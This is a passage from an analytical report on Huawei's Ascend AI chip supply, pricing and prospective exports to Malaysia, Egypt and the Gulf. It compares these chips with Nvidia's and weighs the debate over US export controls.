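Asked at the same roundtable whether Huawei would take its 950 systems abroad, Xu said the company could not meet demand in China and had no plans for a full international expansion. But Xu said several countries had "very strong demand", and that Huawei was testing with them and supplying some of them in limited volume. The Chinese version of the answer is slightly more restrictive, with "a small number of countries" and "very small" volumes.

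This is the clearest statement from Huawei that some Ascend supply has gone abroad, but Xu named no country or chip and did not say whether customers bought the hardware or rented it. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which relays an article in The Register, mentions a limited number of foreign customers but does not name them.

Chinese demand could absorb everything Huawei makes. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told the roundtable that six or seven leading Chinese AI laboratories would try to train much larger models over the next two years. Liao said this would take infrastructure on the scale of a cluster of about 256,000 chips that Huawei was already installing and testing. Six such clusters would need slightly more than 1.5 million chips, about the same as Epoch AI's whole estimate for 2026.

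Those customers have few alternatives. According to 金角财经, Nvidia's licensed sales of its H200 chip to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July 2026. Xu, citing Huawei's data, said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market.

Rising prices show that supply has tightened. Reuters reported that Huawei's quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, depending on the contract, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). The price of the older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market at several times what foreign buyers pay.

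The price increase makes Huawei's chips less attractive to anyone who can buy from Nvidia. At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed for the 950DT, Nvidia's $40,000 B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar. At the price Reuters reported, it offers more than six times as much. The two chips were also level on memory bandwidth per dollar at the assumed price, but at the reported price the B300 offers nearly twice as much. Huawei may quote foreign governments a different price, but it could sell any chip it discounts for them at a higher price in China.

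Even so, the shortage does not prevent the small exports that Huawei has discussed. The 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid are about one in 750 of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei could supply them with little effect on its Chinese customers. If Malaysia spent its entire $494 million programme budget on 910C boards at the September price, it would get about 30,000, or 7% of the year's estimated 910C output. The real number would be far lower, because the budget also has to cover buildings, networks and power. Huawei could not spare a million chips for a Gulf order, because that would take two-thirds of its annual production.

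Shortage probably also explains why Huawei has mostly offered older models for sale abroad. Chinese customers presumably wanted the 910B less than the 910C in 2025, and the arrival of the 950 may have freed some 910Cs for Malaysia a year later. Memory may also have been a factor. Most of Huawei's stockpiled HBM is an older type that does not fit the 950DT, so exporting a 910C does not mean making one fewer 950DT. But the 910C's rising price shows that Chinese customers still want it, and Huawei's offer to Egypt included the newest chip, so Huawei does not seem to have a firm rule about which chips it exports.

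A government that builds a data centre around old stock of the 910B or 910C may struggle to expand it later or replace failed parts, unless Huawei sets some chips aside. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes no new 910Bs, and production of the 910C may end when the Korean memory runs out.

Renting out chips suits Huawei better than selling them, though this too is inference. Huawei gets the chips back when the customer leaves, and it can raise the price if supply tightens. It can also use plentiful 950PRs to process prompts and scarce 950DTs to generate answers, without asking the customer to buy the right mixture. It loses some of this flexibility if it installs the chips abroad, as it would under the Latin American plan that Patrick described. Even with renting, Chinese customers can't use the chips while foreign customers are using them.

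### The outlook to 2028

SemiAnalysis expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% to 65% over the same period as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Epoch AI still estimates that Ascends with Chinese HBM will provide nearly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, up from about 120,000 in 2026.

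This growth would leave less to spare than it seems. Huawei's total from all sources in 2026 is already 880,000, and part of that depends on a stockpile of Korean memory that will run out. Huawei may even have a difficult 2027, because CXMT will still be expanding. It could fill the gap with more chips like the 950PR or with smuggled memory, but the world memory market looks unlikely to ease soon. Micron expects supply to stay tight beyond 2027, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*.

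Huawei plans to have the Ascend 960DT, the first version of its next chip, ready in the first quarter of 2027. ServerNews expects the 960PR in the third quarter and the 970 in 2028. Under Huawei's roadmap, performance doubles with each generation, so a 960 should come close to an H100.

How Huawei achieves the doubling affects how much computing power it can export. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same process as the 950, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A chip with twice the silicon uses at least twice as much of SMIC's output. If SMIC's capacity is the limit, Huawei would get half as many chips and no more computing power in total. If memory is the limit, the 960 increases that total only if Huawei gives it less HBM for each unit of computing speed.

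New optical links in the 960 systems should save power. According to 金角财经, one large system needs 5,500 of Huawei's new modules instead of 48,000 conventional ones and uses over 550 kilowatts less. This lowers the cost of running existing chips but doesn't increase the number Huawei can make.

The 960 could make the 950 easier to export, as the 950 seems to have done for the 910C. Chinese laboratories that want the best hardware would move to the 960, and Huawei could offer the 950 abroad. But Huawei had a separate stock of memory and many TSMC dies for the 910C, whereas it will probably make the 950 and 960 on the same SMIC production lines. Every 950 it makes for a foreign customer in 2027 may therefore use capacity it wants for the 960.

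## What exports would change in the competition over computing power

Malaysia has the largest known budget of any foreign government considering Ascend chips, so its $494 million programme gives a rough idea of how much computing power Huawei might export in one deal. The government has not said how many chips it wants (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*), so any estimate depends on assumptions.

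### The size of a Malaysian order

Suppose half of the money goes on chips and the rest on buildings, power, networks and staff, and that each chip costs $20,000. Epoch AI assumed that price for the 950DT, and it is used here because nobody has published an export price for the 910C. In China, the 910C cost more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400) in September 2026, so $20,000 would include a moderate premium for exports. Malaysia would then get about 12,000 chips, or 3% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

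At 0.8 of an H100 each, these chips would provide nearly 10,000 H100-equivalents on paper, but they might provide less in practice. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations analysis of Huawei's output. That would reduce the total to about 7,400.

American exports are much larger. In November 2025 the US authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not make clear whether the limit is per company or shared.

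The GB300's AI processor, the B300, is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 on four-bit numbers. Since a 950 counts as half an H100, a B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s. Each Gulf company could therefore buy about 120,000 H100-equivalents, 12 times as many as Malaysia would get from Huawei. The B300 is especially fast on four-bit numbers, so the ratio would be smaller for other work, but still large.

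McGuire describes the computing power of 35,000 GB300s as comparable to half of Huawei's 2025 output, even on his high estimate of 800,000 chips. Half seems too high. If each 910C equals 0.8 H100s, 800,000 of them equal 640,000 H100s, and 35,000 B300s provide less than a fifth of that. He may have counted two processors per GB300, since Nvidia also uses the name for a module that contains two, but the share would still be under 40%.

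### What Washington now offers

The Gulf approvals were only a beginning. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls 35,000 chips modest because a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000. Middle East AI News reports in *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* that an earlier framework allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. If they were all B300s, one year's quota would provide nearly twice as much computing power as Huawei's output in 2026.

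The first batch of chips did not reach the UAE until May 2026, a year after the US and UAE governments announced their partnership. In July BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries (Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud business Core42 can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Among its reasons, BIS cited the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive US technology (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). But the approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it (Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*).

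In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government can support them with finance and diplomacy. Huawei can offer a similar package because it makes chips, servers and networking equipment and runs its own cloud. The American packages have better chips, available in much larger numbers, but each country has to negotiate for access.

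### What a buyer gets for its money

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on cost than on total output, but the comparison depends on which Ascend a country buys. The table uses Epoch AI's price for the B300 and, for the Ascends, the prices in China that Reuters reported in September 2026. Export prices may differ.

| Chip | Approximate price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 |
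|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 3.4 | $12,000 | 200 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 0.8 | $21,000 | 195 GB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | $11,900 | 0.5 | $24,000 | 134 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | 0.5 | $75,000 | 107 GB/s |

The 910C is the best value of the three Ascends. It costs less than twice as much as the B300 for the same computing speed and almost matches it on memory bandwidth per dollar. A government that mainly wants to run finished models could reasonably consider it. The 950DT, which Huawei offered to Egypt, is a poor buy at the Chinese price, so Huawei would probably need to discount it heavily to compete on cost.

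Memory may also explain why reports on the 950 seem to conflict. Epoch AI rates the chip at half an H100, while analysts cited in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) called it roughly comparable to the newer H200 by some measures. The 950DT comes much closer to the H200 in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

The table leaves out electricity, networking and software. Software can matter more than the price of the chip, because a buyer could easily lose what it saves on chips through badly tuned software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

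### CUDA, CANN and lock-in

A developer usually writes a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each calculation to a small program, called a kernel, that an engineer has tuned for a particular chip. Nvidia's software layer is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN. The same model can in principle run on either, but a new model often needs kernels that nobody has yet tuned for Ascend, so the developer has to write them or accept slow ones.

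Training a model on Ascend chips is harder than running a finished one. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. A government contractor in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur would have less expertise than DeepSeek and probably less help from Huawei. To run a finished model, a foreign buyer can use work that Chinese laboratories have already done. DeepSeek publishes its models, and once someone has adapted one for Ascend and released the code, engineers elsewhere can use that code.

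A first installation could therefore be worth more to Huawei than the revenue from it. Local engineers would learn CANN, which would give their agency a reason to order Ascend chips again. Adeli adds that the chip supplier may also provide the cloud software, maintenance, security systems and later generations of hardware. In Egypt, the Huawei system would have supported the national population database and civil registry, which a government would be reluctant to move once they were running on it.

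Even 12,000 chips, let alone 2,000, may not lock a country in to Huawei. The 910C requires an older style of programming, in which one instruction works on a whole row of numbers. Huawei added hardware to the 950 for the style that CUDA uses, so engineers who learn to write kernels for the 910C would have to relearn part of the job. Huawei has also released much of CANN as open source and is connecting Ascend to PyTorch and other common tools. These changes make it easier to move from Nvidia to Huawei, but also to move back.

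Foreign buyers would also do little to improve CANN itself. Nvidia improves CUDA partly by working with leading AI companies that push its chips to their limits. Huawei can get the same kind of help from Chinese laboratories, which have far more Ascends than any foreign customer would.

### Bargaining with Washington

Egypt soon had an alternative to Huawei's bid. On 9 September 2026, a week after Xi's visit, Egypt announced plans for a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre with Nvidia technology. The first phase, of 20 megawatts, will cost $200 million over three years (Estado de Minas, 2026, *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão*, carrying an AFP report). The developers are Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa. Later that month the government was preparing an agreement with Nvidia on computing, skills and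 start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*).

At Soliman's ratio, 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips. These would cost about $4 billion at B300 prices, so the headline $1 billion probably does not pay for all of them. Even so, the project could easily provide more computing power than Huawei's bid. If 40% of the first phase's budget were spent on B300s, Egypt would get 2,000 of them, with nearly seven times the computing power of the 2,008 Ascends that Huawei proposed.

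The timing suggests that Huawei's bid helped Egypt but does not prove it, since the developers may have been planning the data centre for months. Egypt could also still buy Ascends for the government systems Huawei was bidding to supply. The tactic can also go wrong. The licence requirement BIS introduced in November 2026 covers Malaysia. BIS did not link it to Huawei, but the Malaysian government now has to ask Washington for something it could previously buy more freely.

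American officials seem to take small sales seriously because of what might follow. Stan pointed out that a completed sale would show that foreign demand exists and that Huawei can now supply it. Chinese technology deals in the Middle East so far give less cause for alarm. Lee describes them as broader than they are deep. There have been dozens in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, but many concern surveillance or smart cities, and the largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture.

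### Chips without American conditions

G42 and Humain had to accept what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department has not published them, and Soliman argues that it should, so that other buyers know what to expect. Such conditions usually aim to keep China from getting the chips or access to them. An Ascend buyer would not face these conditions, though Huawei or Beijing could impose their own.

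For the US, the loss of oversight would matter more than the risk of diversion, since there would be little reason to smuggle Chinese chips back into China. American officials could not require reports on who was using an Ascend cluster, or threaten to withhold the next shipment if a government used it for repression. But the amount of computing power beyond their oversight would be small. McGuire estimated that xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest AI data centre operating in late 2025, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. The Malaysian cluster would have less than 4% of Colossus's computing power. That could support a great deal of surveillance, but it would not make Malaysia a leading developer of AI models.

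Every chip Huawei sells abroad is one that a Chinese laboratory cannot use. Exporting 12,000 910Cs to Malaysia would take almost 10,000 H100-equivalents away from Chinese developers, so an American official who worries mainly about Chinese AI might even welcome the sale. But Huawei might gain a lasting foothold abroad while giving up few chips. Beijing faces the same trade-off, and while chips are so scarce in China, large exports would directly slow Chinese laboratories.

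### Do export controls help Huawei?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the US should compete for foreign markets and "maximize our exports" while protecting national security. If American companies cannot sell to a country, Huawei gets the revenue to develop its next chip and the developers to improve its software. China is his main evidence. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market there before the controls. The research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and expected it to fall to 8% in 2026, and Huawei's to rise to about 50%.

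*Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that US controls pushed Huawei to build its own supply chain. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019, but after US restrictions Huawei moved production to mainland China and was making the 910B there by 2022. However, McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for the 910B and 910C in 2023 and 2024. Much of Huawei's apparent progress under the controls therefore came from evading them.

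McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, thinks Huawei has too few chips to fill any gap that American companies leave. He calculates that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold between late 2025 and 2027, it would provide less than half as much computing power a year as Nvidia. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he also rejected Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. The disagreement crosses party lines. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* also defends the controls, as a way to prolong the American lead rather than a permanent barrier.

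The Gulf is a fair test of whether American delays lead buyers to choose Huawei. Buyers there waited from May to November 2025 for a major approval, and the UAE waited another six months for its first chips. Huawei offered chips throughout but sold none there, probably because a couple of thousand 910Bs could not replace the Nvidia chips the Gulf states were waiting for. A smaller country might decide differently, because Huawei could fill its whole order.

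In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China, partly, according to McGuire, because officials thought Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that license applications would be denied with case-by-case review. McGuire warned that this could increase Huawei's exports. If Chinese companies had plenty of H200s, Huawei could sell its own chips abroad without leaving them short.

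That has not happened, because Nvidia has sold very few H200s in China. By the time Washington allowed the sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. This is a problem for both sides of the argument. Huang's supporters have to explain why permission to sell did not win back the market, though they can say it came too late. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but it now looks more like a lasting policy.

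The controls probably helped Huawei at home, where they removed its main competitor and gave Beijing a reason to support it. Abroad they have mostly hurt it, because they limit how many chips it can make and how good those chips are. Even defenders of the controls do not expect these limits to last indefinitely. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that the controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. It also reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was less worried than before about China's supply of advanced chips.

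### Control over data and supply

Foreign governments describe their aims differently from either camp in Washington. Malaysia wants to keep sensitive government information inside the country, and the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would manage the project (Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia wants to do more than consume technology developed abroad. In September, Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the discussions as saying that the government regarded the choice of chips as purely commercial.

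Huawei's chips have no clear advantage in keeping data at home. That depends mostly on where the machines are, who runs them and which country's laws apply to the operator. Telekom Malaysia could keep the same data in the same building on Nvidia chips. A Huawei system might still appeal to officials who fear American surveillance more than Chinese surveillance, but Malaysia would be replacing one foreign supplier with another.

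The worry about supply is better founded. Washington has repeatedly changed its rules on who may buy AI chips, and even G42's approval has an end date. Huawei can present itself as a supplier that kept producing after the US tried to cut it off. Beijing has answered American controls with self-reliance, and that approach may persuade governments that expect similar pressure.

Huawei's independence from Washington does not guarantee chips for buyers outside China. The company cannot meet demand in China, and Beijing could restrict exports if Chinese laboratories ran short. Chips already in a data centre would keep working if exports stopped, whether they came from Huawei or Nvidia, so the main risk is to later expansion and maintenance. A country could reduce that risk by buying from both companies, but Washington might treat the Ascend purchases as a reason to withhold Nvidia chips.
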